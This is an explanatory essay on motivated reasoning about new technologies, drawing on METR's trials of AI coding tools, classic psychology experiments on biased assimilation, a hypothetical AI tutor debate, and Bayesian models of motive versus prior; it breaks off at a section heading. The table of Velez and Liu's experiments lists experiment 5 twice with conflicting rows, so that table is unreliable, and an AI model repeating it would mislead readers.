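# Motivated reasoning about new technologies: how enthusiasm and scepticism distort judgements of their benefits

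## What is motivated reasoning about a technology?

Motivated reasoning is searching for, weighing or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one wants to reach. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological research, lists demonstrations of it on subjects from capital punishment and gun control to climate change and nanotechnology. New technologies are a natural subject for it because people often want them to work well or badly. They may have built the technology or bought shares in it, or they may fear that it will take their jobs.

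*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. Before the trial, the developers expected on average that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

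Readers with different attitudes reacted differently to this finding. In a post that borrows the paper's title, the blogger lmorchard wrote after a month of AI-assisted coding that the result "directly contradicts my experience", and immediately pointed to the small sample and special setting, while conceding that he or she may have "drunk too much Kool-Aid". A sceptical post, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, hoped the paper would appear in the news feeds of chief executives who want to shrink their workforces with AI. Both reactions are reasonable up to a point, since sixteen people is a small sample and those executives would benefit from reading the paper.

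But if the same sixteen developers had been 20% faster with AI, the enthusiast might have shared the paper and the sceptic might have objected that the sample was too small. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier company trial that did find such a speedup. In that trial, by Paradis and colleagues, developers with AI were 21% faster on tasks the researchers had set. It is reasonable to object that those tasks were artificial. Reasoning is motivated when the weight someone gives to sample size or artificial tasks depends on whether the result favours the technology.

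*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals, and most later work rests on this distinction. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion regardless of the evidence. A programmer deciding whether to pay for a coding tool has mainly an accuracy goal, but after a year of recommending it to colleagues has probably acquired a directional goal as well. Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two goals as separate, so a person can badly want to be right and also badly want the tool to work. Evidence is congenial when it supports what a person already believes or wishes were true. METR's 19% figure, for example, was congenial to sceptics.

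People rarely believe a conclusion just because they want it to be true. In Kunda's account, they also need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Such justifications are easy to find for technologies because claims about their benefits depend on many factors.

### The parts of a benefit claim

A benefit claim is a claim that a technology improves a named outcome by some amount, for some people, compared with some alternative. The 20% claim has an outcome (time), a size (20%) and a population (programmers). It also needs a comparison, presumably with working without the tool, and a date, presumably now, but people who repeat such claims tend to leave both out.

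Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and closely related concepts, of which a typical paper used about six. Even the time to finish a task might be measured with a clock in one paper and by a developer's agreement with a statement in another. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Wittig and colleagues call their test of this difference exploratory, since many results come from the same papers. They also point out that part of the difference comes from ambiguous questionnaire answers. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse.

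People can support the view they already favour by choosing which outcome to cite, without misquoting anyone. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied with the tool and around 60% reported saving less than an hour. An enthusiast can cite the first figure and a sceptic the second. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because value and speed can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken many hours by hand, even if the dashboard has little value.

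The size of an effect leaves room too, even after the outcome is fixed. Becker and colleagues compare the average time per task when developers may use AI, $T_{\text{AI}}$, with the average when they may not, $T_{\text{ban}}$, and define the effect as

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_{\text{ban}}} - 1,$$

so that a saving of 20% is S = −0.20 and their own result is S = +0.19. The 95% confidence interval around that result, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%. The figure fell to 19% once the analysis allowed for the AI tasks having been somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A reader who wanted a more damning number could find one in the paper, and a reader who wanted the effect to vanish could point to the low end of the interval. Units help as well: someone who needs 20% less time per task gets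 through 25% more tasks per hour, and "25% more productive" sounds better.

The word "programmers" covers both beginners writing small new programs and the developers in METR's trial, who had an average of five years' experience with their own projects, most of them large and old. Wittig and colleagues find that junior developers seem to gain more from AI, while the results for senior developers conflict. An enthusiast can therefore dismiss the METR trial as a study of unusual people, and a sceptic can dismiss trials that used easy exercises. Becker and colleagues tried to stop readers from overgeneralising their result by listing what it does not show, first of all that AI fails to speed up most developers.

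The comparison is the easiest part to forget. METR compared permission to use AI with a ban on it. This is a little different from comparing use with non-use, because developers prompted no AI at all in 16% of the AI-permitted tasks whose screen recordings the researchers labelled. The baseline can also shift. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that developers who rely on AI lose some of their unaided skill. The tool would then appear to save more time only because working without it had become slower.

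The developers in the first trial worked mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less. Some posts then announced an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this, and was right, since METR called the data an unreliable signal. But METR also thought that the distortion in the data probably hid some of the benefit, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. Taking "unreliable" to mean that AI may still slow developers down as much as ever therefore misrepresents the report too, in the opposite direction.

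METR's staff had faced the same difficulty as authors. METR (2025) describes a choice between two headings for the main chart of the first trial, one stating that AI slows developers down and the other that developers overestimate the speedup. Both were true, but the overestimate had stronger evidence and was more likely to hold elsewhere. However, many METR researchers believed that AI was advancing fast, and playing down the slowdown would have suited that belief. They put the slowdown in the heading, with as many qualifiers as would fit, such as the developers' experience and the size of the projects.

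### Motivated error, unmotivated error and different priors

Suppose a developer reports that a tool saves them 20% of their time, but careful timing shows no saving. One explanation is that the error is motivated. The developer has championed the tool at work, remembers the afternoon when it wrote a whole module, and does not dwell on the morning they spent undoing its edits. The error is motivated because it depends on the developer's wish for the tool to work. If they had spent the year arguing against the tool, they would have given a lower estimate for the same week's work.

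People can also arrive at the same wrong figure through an error that involves no wish. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 1,237 people, asking some to predict how long simple tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, and timing others as they did them. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average. Predictions for work with an AI chatbot were almost a minute too short, and overall the chatbot saved no time. Participants did rate the work as less effortful with the chatbot, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake a task that felt easier for one that went faster. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which reports three more studies with 2,691 participants, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds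 on such tasks when it saved 7.5, and that using AI made the misjudgement worse.

A systematic gap of this kind between estimates and measured results is called miscalibration, whatever its cause, and the cause here is uncertain. In the first of these papers, participants who disliked thinking expected AI to save them more time. They may have wanted to believe that AI would spare them the effort, or the tasks may have seemed longer to them.

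Two people can also disagree about the 20% without either having made a mistake, because they may start with different priors, the probabilities they gave the claim before seeing the new evidence. Someone who has read the earlier trials, with speedups of 21% and 56%, has grounds to treat one trial of sixteen people as a probable exception. Someone who maintains a large old codebase full of unwritten rules has grounds to find the slowdown unsurprising. Both can lower their confidence in the claim after reading METR's paper and still be far apart. More shared evidence should bring them closer, whereas a person with a strong directional goal may find a new reason to discount each study.

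These cases are hard to tell apart in practice because people usually already believe what they want to be true. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s used prior beliefs and expectations to explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues add that a person may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it to be true because they sincerely believe it.

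A wrong estimate reveals little about its cause, and the developers in METR's trial are a good example. The trial did not separate wishful thinking from other causes of error. Economists who forecast the result expected AI to cut the time by 39%. Most were academics or doctoral students, with no code in the trial and a payment on offer for accuracy, so ordinary expectations could account for the developers' forecast of 24%. Those expectations account less well for the 20% that developers reported after doing the work. The developers may have confused ease with speed, and 69% of them kept using Cursor, the AI code editor from the trial, after it ended. But their reports on whether AI made the work less effortful were mixed. Pride in a new skill could also have played a part.

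An enthusiast is a person with a favourable attitude to a technology, and a sceptic is a person with an unfavourable one. Either attitude can rest on good evidence, and a motivated belief can be true. For example, an investor might have insisted in mid-2025, for the sake of the share price, that coding tools would soon speed up experienced developers. Going by METR's later judgement, the investor would probably have been right despite reasoning badly.

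### Why new technologies invite it

Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems most prevalent when information is ambiguous and easy to bend. Early evidence about a technology is usually like that, because it comes from a few small studies that measure different things in different people. They also say that the need to get by in the real world naturally limits the bias. For example, believing oneself a gifted athlete is little use if the next race will show otherwise. Claims about a new technology often concern effects that are years away, so they can't be tested this way for a long time.

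Many workers have an immediate stake in AI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 58% of daily AI users said that AI had bolstered their job security and 52% linked it to higher pay. These users have a reason to think well of AI, while workers whose employers hope to replace them with it have a reason to think badly of it. Both groups may also know the tools better than most outsiders do.

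Platformer notes that productivity studies lag far behind AI development, so enthusiasts can answer almost any disappointing result with "that was an old model", and they are often right. Sceptics, meanwhile, can keep quoting a slowdown from early 2025 as though it described current tools. Researchers cannot always fix this by repeating the experiment. In METR's second experiment, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, which removed some of the people with the highest expectations from the data. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

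## How does wanting a conclusion change the handling of evidence?

Suppose a school has used an AI tutor in its maths lessons for a year and must decide whether to keep it. One teacher argued for the trial and hopes the tutor worked, while another argued against it and hopes it failed. They have watched the same lessons and can look up the same marks. Kunda's theory describes how each could still reach the conclusion they hoped for while believing they simply followed the evidence.

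### From a wish to a conclusion

People begin by asking whether what they hope for is true, so the enthusiast asks whether the tutor helped and the sceptic asks whether it did harm. Anyone testing an idea tends to look for cases that fit it, even if they don't care about the answer, so the enthusiast thinks first of pupils who improved and the sceptic of pupils who got stuck. Each then recalls rules for judging these cases, such as how many pupils make a fair sample or whether a teacher's impression counts as evidence. They may also invent a theory to connect what they have recalled, for example that shy pupils will ask a machine what they would never ask in front of the class. If the resulting argument would not persuade an outsider, they have to drop the conclusion or settle for a weaker one.

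Neither teacher notices that they would have remembered different pupils and different rules if they had hoped for the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this, but concedes that the evidence for a biased search of memory is mostly indirect and that the case for it is "by no means ironclad".

The need to justify a conclusion limits how far wanting it can distort someone's judgement. In an experiment that Kunda describes, Klein and Kunda showed participants a stranger getting a perfect score at history trivia. Participants who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected him as a partner. They also thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck mattered more, which made his score seem less impressive. But even they rated him above average, since nobody could justify calling a perfect score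 bad.

Ambiguous evidence leaves people more room to reach the conclusion they want. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people are more likely to see themselves as above average on traits with many possible meanings, such as sensitivity, and that this tendency shrinks when they have to use a specific definition. "Helping pupils learn" is at least as vague as sensitivity. If the school had chosen one exam and one comparison class before the trial, both teachers would have much less room to interpret the results as they wished.

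Having too little information also makes it harder for people to believe what they want. Omoto and Borgida found that when men knew only a woman's taste in things like food and colours, those who expected to date her rated her no more likable than those who expected only a brief meeting. In earlier experiments with richer descriptions, people did rate their prospective dates more favourably. Kunda infers that people need some information to support the conclusion they want. Users of a new technology soon have plenty, since every lesson with the tutor gives them another anecdote.

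### Where the bias gets in

The teachers can go wrong in choosing what to read, even if everything they read is true. The enthusiast might pick the tutor company's case studies and the sceptic a forum full of complaints. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied such choices in two experiments with 126 and 136 politics students. Each student could open eight of 16 hidden arguments about either gun control or affirmative action, each labelled with its source. The researchers asked them to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students. The third who knew most about politics still took 70–75% of their arguments from their own side. In this group, opponents of stricter gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

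According to Hutmacher and colleagues, other researchers have found that people in many settings, even clinical psychologists making diagnoses, prefer information that supports their existing views. The strength of this preference varies a lot. People also read opposing arguments to find flaws in them, so a sceptic who has studied all of a technology company's brochures may be no fairer than one who has read none.

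People can also bias what they find by deciding when to stop looking. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it turned green. For some, green meant that they had the deficiency, and for others that they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, participants hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards, most of them unfavourable. People who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good, while people who disliked the student stopped after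 a few.

Stopping early can mislead even someone who counts every case honestly. Suppose that the tutor makes no difference, so that any lesson with it is equally likely to go better or worse than usual. A teacher who watches exactly five lessons will see more good ones than bad half the time. An enthusiast who watches up to five, but stops as soon as the good lessons outnumber the bad, will end up with a favourable count with probability

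$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{2}{32} = \frac{11}{16},$$

or about 69%. The three terms are the chances of first getting ahead after one, three and five lessons. A sceptic who stops as soon as the bad lessons are ahead has the same 69% chance of finding the opposite.

People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the classic experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). From 151 Stanford undergraduates they chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment, and gave them all two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that a general preference for one method could not explain a preference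 for one finding.

The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but gave a much lower score to the one that found deterrence (−2.1) than to the other (−0.3). Their criticisms were legitimate, such as small samples and missing controls. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, which means rating evidence as stronger when it supports one's view than when it opposes it.

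Taber and Lodge found the same pattern when students rated four arguments on each side, and they also timed the reading. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with strong views or more political knowledge spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25–50%. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. They recorded more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were hostile.

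The teachers might treat studies from other schools the same way. If a study shows no improvement in marks, the enthusiast reads the methods section and discovers that pupils used the tutor for only 20 minutes a week. If another shows a large improvement, the sceptic discovers that all the classes had volunteered. Both objections are fair, but each teacher looked for flaws only in the study with the unwelcome result.

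People may rate unwelcome evidence more harshly because it conflicts with their prior beliefs, rather than because they want it to be wrong. Kunda tried to separate these explanations by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine, or among women when the article described the risk as mild. In a later experiment with Sherman, people rated a caffeine study's methods as less sound when its findings were bad news for them. However, they still distinguished the study's stronger parts from its weaker ones, so the bias did not stop them from reading carefully.

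People who read a study fairly can still choose what to compare its result with. Suppose the pupils' average mark rose by six points in the year with the tutor. The enthusiast recalls that last year's class gained four, while the sceptic cites a nearby class that had extra lessons with a human tutor and gained nine. A head teacher should want to hear about both. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in politics, where people compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how politicians actually behave.

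Wanting a conclusion can also bring people closer to the correct method, by leading them to use a statistical rule they would otherwise ignore. Ginossar and Trope gave people a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Most people rely on the witness and neglect the base rate, here the prior probability that the cab would be green. But when they asked participants to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, the participants used the base rate and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green when the base rate was low. Kunda notes that the participants may just have thought harder, since the experiment did not show whether they would also use the base rate when it hurt their client.

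Wanting a conclusion can also affect which evidence people remember. At the staff meeting, the enthusiast remembers the boy who finally understood fractions, while the sceptic remembers the girl who copied the tutor's answers all term. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some participants to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. The first group recalled more introverted behaviour and was more likely to begin with an example of it. The effect on memory is probably weaker than the others. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found people were only slightly better at remembering information that suited their views, and more recent work in which selective memory often played no prominent part. They point out that remembering an awkward fact can be useful because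 it gives people time to prepare an answer.

### Does feeling or reasoning come first?

In Kunda's theory, wanting a conclusion biases people through ordinary reasoning. The wish may only determine which question they ask, and their habit of looking for cases that fit it then produces the bias. Sanitioso found that a question can have this effect. People asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour, and then rated themselves as more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted.

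Taber and Lodge instead start from feeling, arguing that a familiar subject automatically brings a like or dislike to mind before the person recalls any facts about it. They also argue that this feeling determines which way the reasoning leans and how far. For example, they expect people to like or dislike Hillary Clinton, then a senator, even before becoming conscious of who she is. They call such reactions hot cognitions. On this view, the sceptical teacher feels dislike on seeing the tutor's logo and thinks of objections afterwards. Psychologists describe a similar process for technologies, called the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from one overall good or bad feeling about it.

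In Kunda's account, feeling also plays a role, because people take bodily arousal as a sign that something is worrying them and start looking for reasons why it might not be true. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who have freely argued against their own opinion often shift their opinion to match what they said, but Cooper, Zanna and Taves found no such shift in people who had taken a tranquilliser.

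The experiments by Taber and Lodge do not settle which account is right. Taber and Lodge predicted that bias would grow with the strength of a person's attitude, and on affirmative action it did. But on gun control, students with weak attitudes in the first experiment were nearly as biased in their ratings as students with strong ones. Many of the written thoughts were bare statements of liking or disliking, even though students were told to leave their feelings aside. That fits a theory in which feeling comes first, but a student might also dislike an argument because they have just spotted a flaw in it, and neither ratings nor reading times can show which happened first.

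### Does contrary evidence harden views?

If people scrutinise unwelcome evidence and readily accept the rest, reading a balanced set of studies might make two opposing groups disagree more. Lord and colleagues concluded that it does. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against. But the researchers asked the students how much their opinions had changed, rather than comparing their opinions before and after.

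The answers also depended on when the researchers asked. After reading only the result of the study that found deterrence, opponents of capital punishment reported moving 0.4 points towards supporting it. After also reading the study's methods and the criticisms and rebuttals that the researchers supplied, they reported moving 0.9 points away. Kunda takes this as a sign that people try to be rational, since they accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it.

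Taber and Lodge avoided the problem of self-reported change by measuring attitudes before and after with the same six questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

$$A_{\text{after}} = C + B \, A_{\text{before}},$$

in which a slope B above 1 means that people ended up further apart than they started. For the most knowledgeable third of the students who rated arguments on affirmative action, B was 1.27. Two such students who began 0.50 apart would on average finish about 0.63 apart. Students who had processed the arguments in the most biased way also moved apart, while the least biased did not. However, every student read arguments, so the experiments had no comparison group to show how much their answers would have changed without any.

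Most later researchers have found little or no hardening. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao concluded that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one. Velez and Liu review the larger tests that followed in *Confronting Core Issues* (2024). Wood and Porter found no hardening across 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. Guess and Coppock found none in three large survey experiments, even though they ran one of them, on gun safety, within days of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In a wide range of survey experiments, Coppock found that people moved towards the evidence by about the same amount wherever they had started.

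These results are compatible with biased assimilation, because someone can call a study weak and still learn something from it. The sceptical teacher might give a favourable study of AI tutors three out of ten and still become slightly less sure that the tutor is useless.

Defenders of the hardening claim replied that people only defend attitudes they care about, and that researchers had been choosing the issues for them. Velez had trained at Stony Brook, where Taber and Lodge worked, and recalls in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* wanting to give their theory "its most generous possible test". Velez and Liu therefore ran what they call tailored experiments. They asked each participant which issue mattered most to them, and GPT-3, an early large language model, then wrote questions and arguments about that issue for that person. Over five experiments, they made the arguments progressively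 harsher.

| Experiment | What participants read | Strength of attitude | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief, neutral arguments for and against | No change | No change |
| 2 | Brief, neutral arguments for and against | No change | Fell |
| 3 | A paragraph arguing against their position | Fell | No change |
| 4 | A vitriolic attack on their position | Rose | Rose |
| 5 | A milder argument against their position | No change | Fell |
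| 5 | A vitriolic attack on their position | Rose | No change |

Velez and Liu used new scales in the last two experiments because many people had given the highest possible answers on the old ones, so their answers could not become more extreme. The fifth experiment is the most informative, since people who read mild arguments and people who read vitriolic ones answered the same questions and were compared with the same group, which read a placebo text. Even in that experiment, vitriol raised only one of the two measures. The strongest version of the hardening claim therefore looks wrong, and the results mainly support a narrower claim about insults.

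The experiments were about political issues, so applying their results to technologies takes some guesswork. If the pattern carries over, a plain table of exam marks would make the sceptical teacher slightly more favourable to the tutor, while an email from a colleague calling the tutor's opponents dinosaurs might make the teacher less favourable.

### What sets it off?

Psychologists understand how people distort evidence better than they understand when people do it. Kunda thought any preference about the outcome could be enough, including a wish to make money or avoid effort. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a narrower view, that such wishes matter only to the extent that they involve how people see themselves. A coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy might resist the news because they want to keep drinking it, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are. The sceptical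 teacher could likewise be avoiding the work of learning new software or defending their idea of what a teacher is for. Hutmacher and colleagues lean towards the narrower view but do not consider it proven, partly because researchers have found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self.

It is also unclear which attitude a researcher should measure. The teacher's dislike of the tutor might be what some psychologists call a surface attitude, based on a deeper one such as a general distrust of large companies. In that case, better exam marks may do little to change it. Yet a person's general outlook can be a poor guide to their views on a particular issue. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of conservatives who strongly support climate policies, and plenty of people who distrust large companies presumably like their products.

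It is similarly uncertain whether wanting a conclusion affects the last step, when people revise their beliefs. Some researchers think that wishes distort the revision itself, so that people adjust more to good news than to bad. Others reply that this apparent difference may be a statistical artefact. Hutmacher and colleagues also describe a proposal that people have no control over this step. On this view, people can choose what to read and how hard to scrutinise it, but what they want has no further influence on how their beliefs then change.

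## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from honest disagreement?

Suppose the school's two teachers read the same outside study, which found that an AI tutor made no difference to pupils' marks. The enthusiast calls the study weak and still thinks the tutor probably works, while the sceptic calls the study solid and becomes almost certain that the tutor doesn't work. These reactions fit biased assimilation, but they could also come from two people who started with different beliefs and had no wish either way.

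### What an honest reader would conclude

Bayes' rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 4:1 on a claim mean that it is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80%. If H is the claim that the tutor helps and E is the study's result, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

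The odds that the tutor helps, after reading the study, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result would be if the tutor helped than if it didn't.

Suppose the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer, and a worthless one has a 50% chance of doing so. If the tutor doesn't help, the chance of a study finding no benefit is 75%, since a sound study always finds none and a worthless one finds none half the time. If the tutor helps, the chance is 25%. A finding of no benefit is therefore 3:1 evidence against the claim that the tutor helps, and a reader who started at 1:1 odds should end at 1:3, or a 25% probability that the claim is true.

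If the enthusiast started at 80%, or 4:1, the same evidence leads to 4:3, or 57%. If the sceptic started at 20%, it leads to 1:12, or about 8%. Both have applied the rule correctly and moved towards the study's result, yet the enthusiast still thinks the tutor is more likely than not to help. They should also now disagree about the study itself:

| Reader | Tutor helps (before) | Tutor helps (after) | Study is sound (before) | Study is sound (after) |
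|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 80% | 57% | 50% | 29% |
| Undecided | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 8% | 50% | 62% |

An enthusiast who expects a sound study to find a benefit has reason to think that a study finding none is more likely to be unsound. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) similarly argues that doubting one source can be more rational than concluding that much of what one knows about a subject is wrong. The students in Lord and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to the study they disagreed with, and they might have been reasoning this way.

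Readers with the same prior can also disagree because one trusts the source more. Suppose two other teachers both start at 50%. One knows the researchers' earlier work and is 90% sure that the study is sound, while the other has heard that a rival company paid for it and puts that chance at 10%. After reading the study, the first should put the chance that the tutor helps at 5%, and the second should put it at 45%.

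### How much evidence of bias fits this account?

Many researchers had attributed Americans' disagreement about climate change to directional goals, meaning the desire to reach a particular conclusion. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that most of the data fit another explanation, that people want accurate beliefs but differ about which sources are credible.

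Feldman and colleagues found that people who were certain about global warming later chose conservative media less often. They may have wanted to protect their belief, or they may have thought that other media were more accurate. Palm and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2014 Democrats came to support more action on climate change and Republicans less. But the two groups may have been hearing different news, and each may have trusted its own party's politicians.

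Motivated reasoning is still hard to tell apart from honest disagreement when everyone is given the same information. Bolsen and Druckman found that a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but had no effect on more knowledgeable Republicans. This last group might have rejected the message because they disliked its conclusion, or because they already had little confidence in climate scientists.

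A person may be reasoning honestly even when a message shifts their view away from what it argues. Zhou gave Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, and three of the messages reduced support. Druckman and McGrath point out that a message can be aimed at someone else. If a well-informed speaker is advising people whose interests conflict with yours, it can make sense to do the opposite of what the speaker recommends. A teacher who hears the tutor company promise head teachers a smaller wage bill might reasonably become less keen on the tutor.

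Druckman and McGrath treat distrust as compatible with an accuracy goal if it comes from beliefs about the source, such as its expertise or honesty, and as directional if it arises because the evidence contradicts an existing belief. The table above shows why this distinction is hard to apply. The enthusiast and the sceptic began with the same trust in the study and came to disagree about it only because of its result, even though neither wanted a particular answer.

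People may also report beliefs they do not hold. Someone may answer a survey question about a policy to show support for their party, and the sceptical teacher might tell colleagues that the tutor is useless but privately be less sure. Druckman and McGrath call this motivated responding. It can look like motivated reasoning in the data even though the person's beliefs have not changed.

The explanation matters to a head teacher who wants to change the sceptic's mind. If the sceptic distrusts the researchers, a similar study by people the sceptic respects could help, but a sceptic who wants the tutor to fail may resist that study too.

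Some prior belief or level of trust can make almost any reaction look reasonable. Druckman and McGrath conclude that directional reasoning is difficult to identify, not that it is rare.

### A motive that looks like a prior

The political scientist Andrew Little proved that, in a simple model of belief, nobody can tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement by watching how people respond to evidence. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, every person who wants to reach a particular conclusion has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold the same beliefs whatever evidence they both saw. Researchers therefore cannot rule out motivated reasoning by showing that someone's reactions fit Bayes' rule.

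Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets out the model behind the result. Suppose there are several possibilities, such as the tutor helping or not helping. Let $q_i$ be the probability that an honest reader would give to possibility i after seeing the evidence, and $p_i$ the probability that a motivated reader settles on. Let $v_i$ be how welcome the possibility is, and d the strength of the motive. The motivated reader chooses the probabilities $p_i$ that maximise

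$$d \sum_i p_i v_i - \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first term is larger when the reader puts more probability on welcome possibilities. The sum after the minus sign, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the reader's beliefs match the honest ones and grows as the two sets of beliefs differ more. The formula therefore expresses a trade-off between Kunda's directional and accuracy goals. Nobody has to do this calculation consciously for the model to apply.

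The probabilities have to add up to 1, which a multiplier λ takes care of. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

$$d v_i - \log p_i + \log q_i - 1 - \lambda = 0,$$

so that $p_i = q_i \, e^{d v_i} \, e^{-1-\lambda}$. The last factor is the same for every possibility and only makes the total come to 1. The result is

$$p_i \propto q_i \, e^{d v_i}.$$

This is Little's solution, except that Little includes the strength of the motive in $v_i$ instead of writing it separately. By Bayes' rule, the honest belief $q_i$ is itself proportional to the prior $\pi_i$ times the likelihood $L_i$, which is the probability of the evidence if possibility i is true. Therefore

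$$p_i \propto \left( \pi_i \, e^{d v_i} \right) L_i.$$

The expression in brackets does not depend on the evidence, so it could be the prior of an unmotivated person who thought the welcome possibility more likely to begin with.

Suppose a hopeful teacher's honest prior is 1:1, and the teacher's motive multiplies the odds that the tutor helps by 4. After reading the study, an honest reader with the same prior would move to 1:3, or 25%. The hopeful teacher ends at 4:3, or 57%, the same as the unmotivated enthusiast who started at 80%. A teacher with an equally strong wish for the tutor to fail ends at 1:12, or about 8%, the same as the unmotivated sceptic who started at 20%.

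Asking the hopeful teacher for a prior before the study wouldn't reveal the motive, because the motive would already have raised that prior from 50% to 80%. A second study of the same strength wouldn't distinguish the hopeful teacher from the honest enthusiast either, since both would move to odds of 4:9, or 31%. *Reasoning about climate change* calls it essential to account for prior beliefs when testing for politically motivated reasoning. Doing so stops researchers from mistaking a prior for a motive, but it also hides any motive that has already shaped the prior.

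The two would even trust the first study equally little. The hopeful teacher's trust in it still falls to 29% if the teacher has no feelings about the researchers and only wants the tutor to work. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) describes a similar effect in a newspaper reader who likes a politician. When the newspaper reports that she is corrupt, the reader can keep a good opinion of her by deciding that the newspaper is biased, without having wanted to think badly of it. Differences in trust, which Druckman and McGrath offer as an innocent explanation, can therefore also come from a motive.

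Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, extends the same model to quantities that can take any value, such as the size of a benefit. If the honest belief follows a bell curve and larger values are steadily more welcome, the motive shifts the estimate upwards in proportion to the variance. If the standard deviation of a teacher's belief about the gain in marks doubled, the teacher would therefore overestimate the gain by four times as much. This fits the earlier finding that wishes influence judgement more when the evidence is ambiguous.

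A motive that works like a prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After five studies, each 3:1 against the tutor, the hopeful teacher would put the probability that it helps below 2%. If the motive instead multiplied the odds by 4 again each time the teacher read an unwelcome study, each result would count as 4:3 in favour of the tutor, and the teacher would become more confident after each one. Researchers can in principle detect this second kind of distortion, but only if they know how much the evidence ought to move that particular reader.

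### Testing people with messages that contain no information

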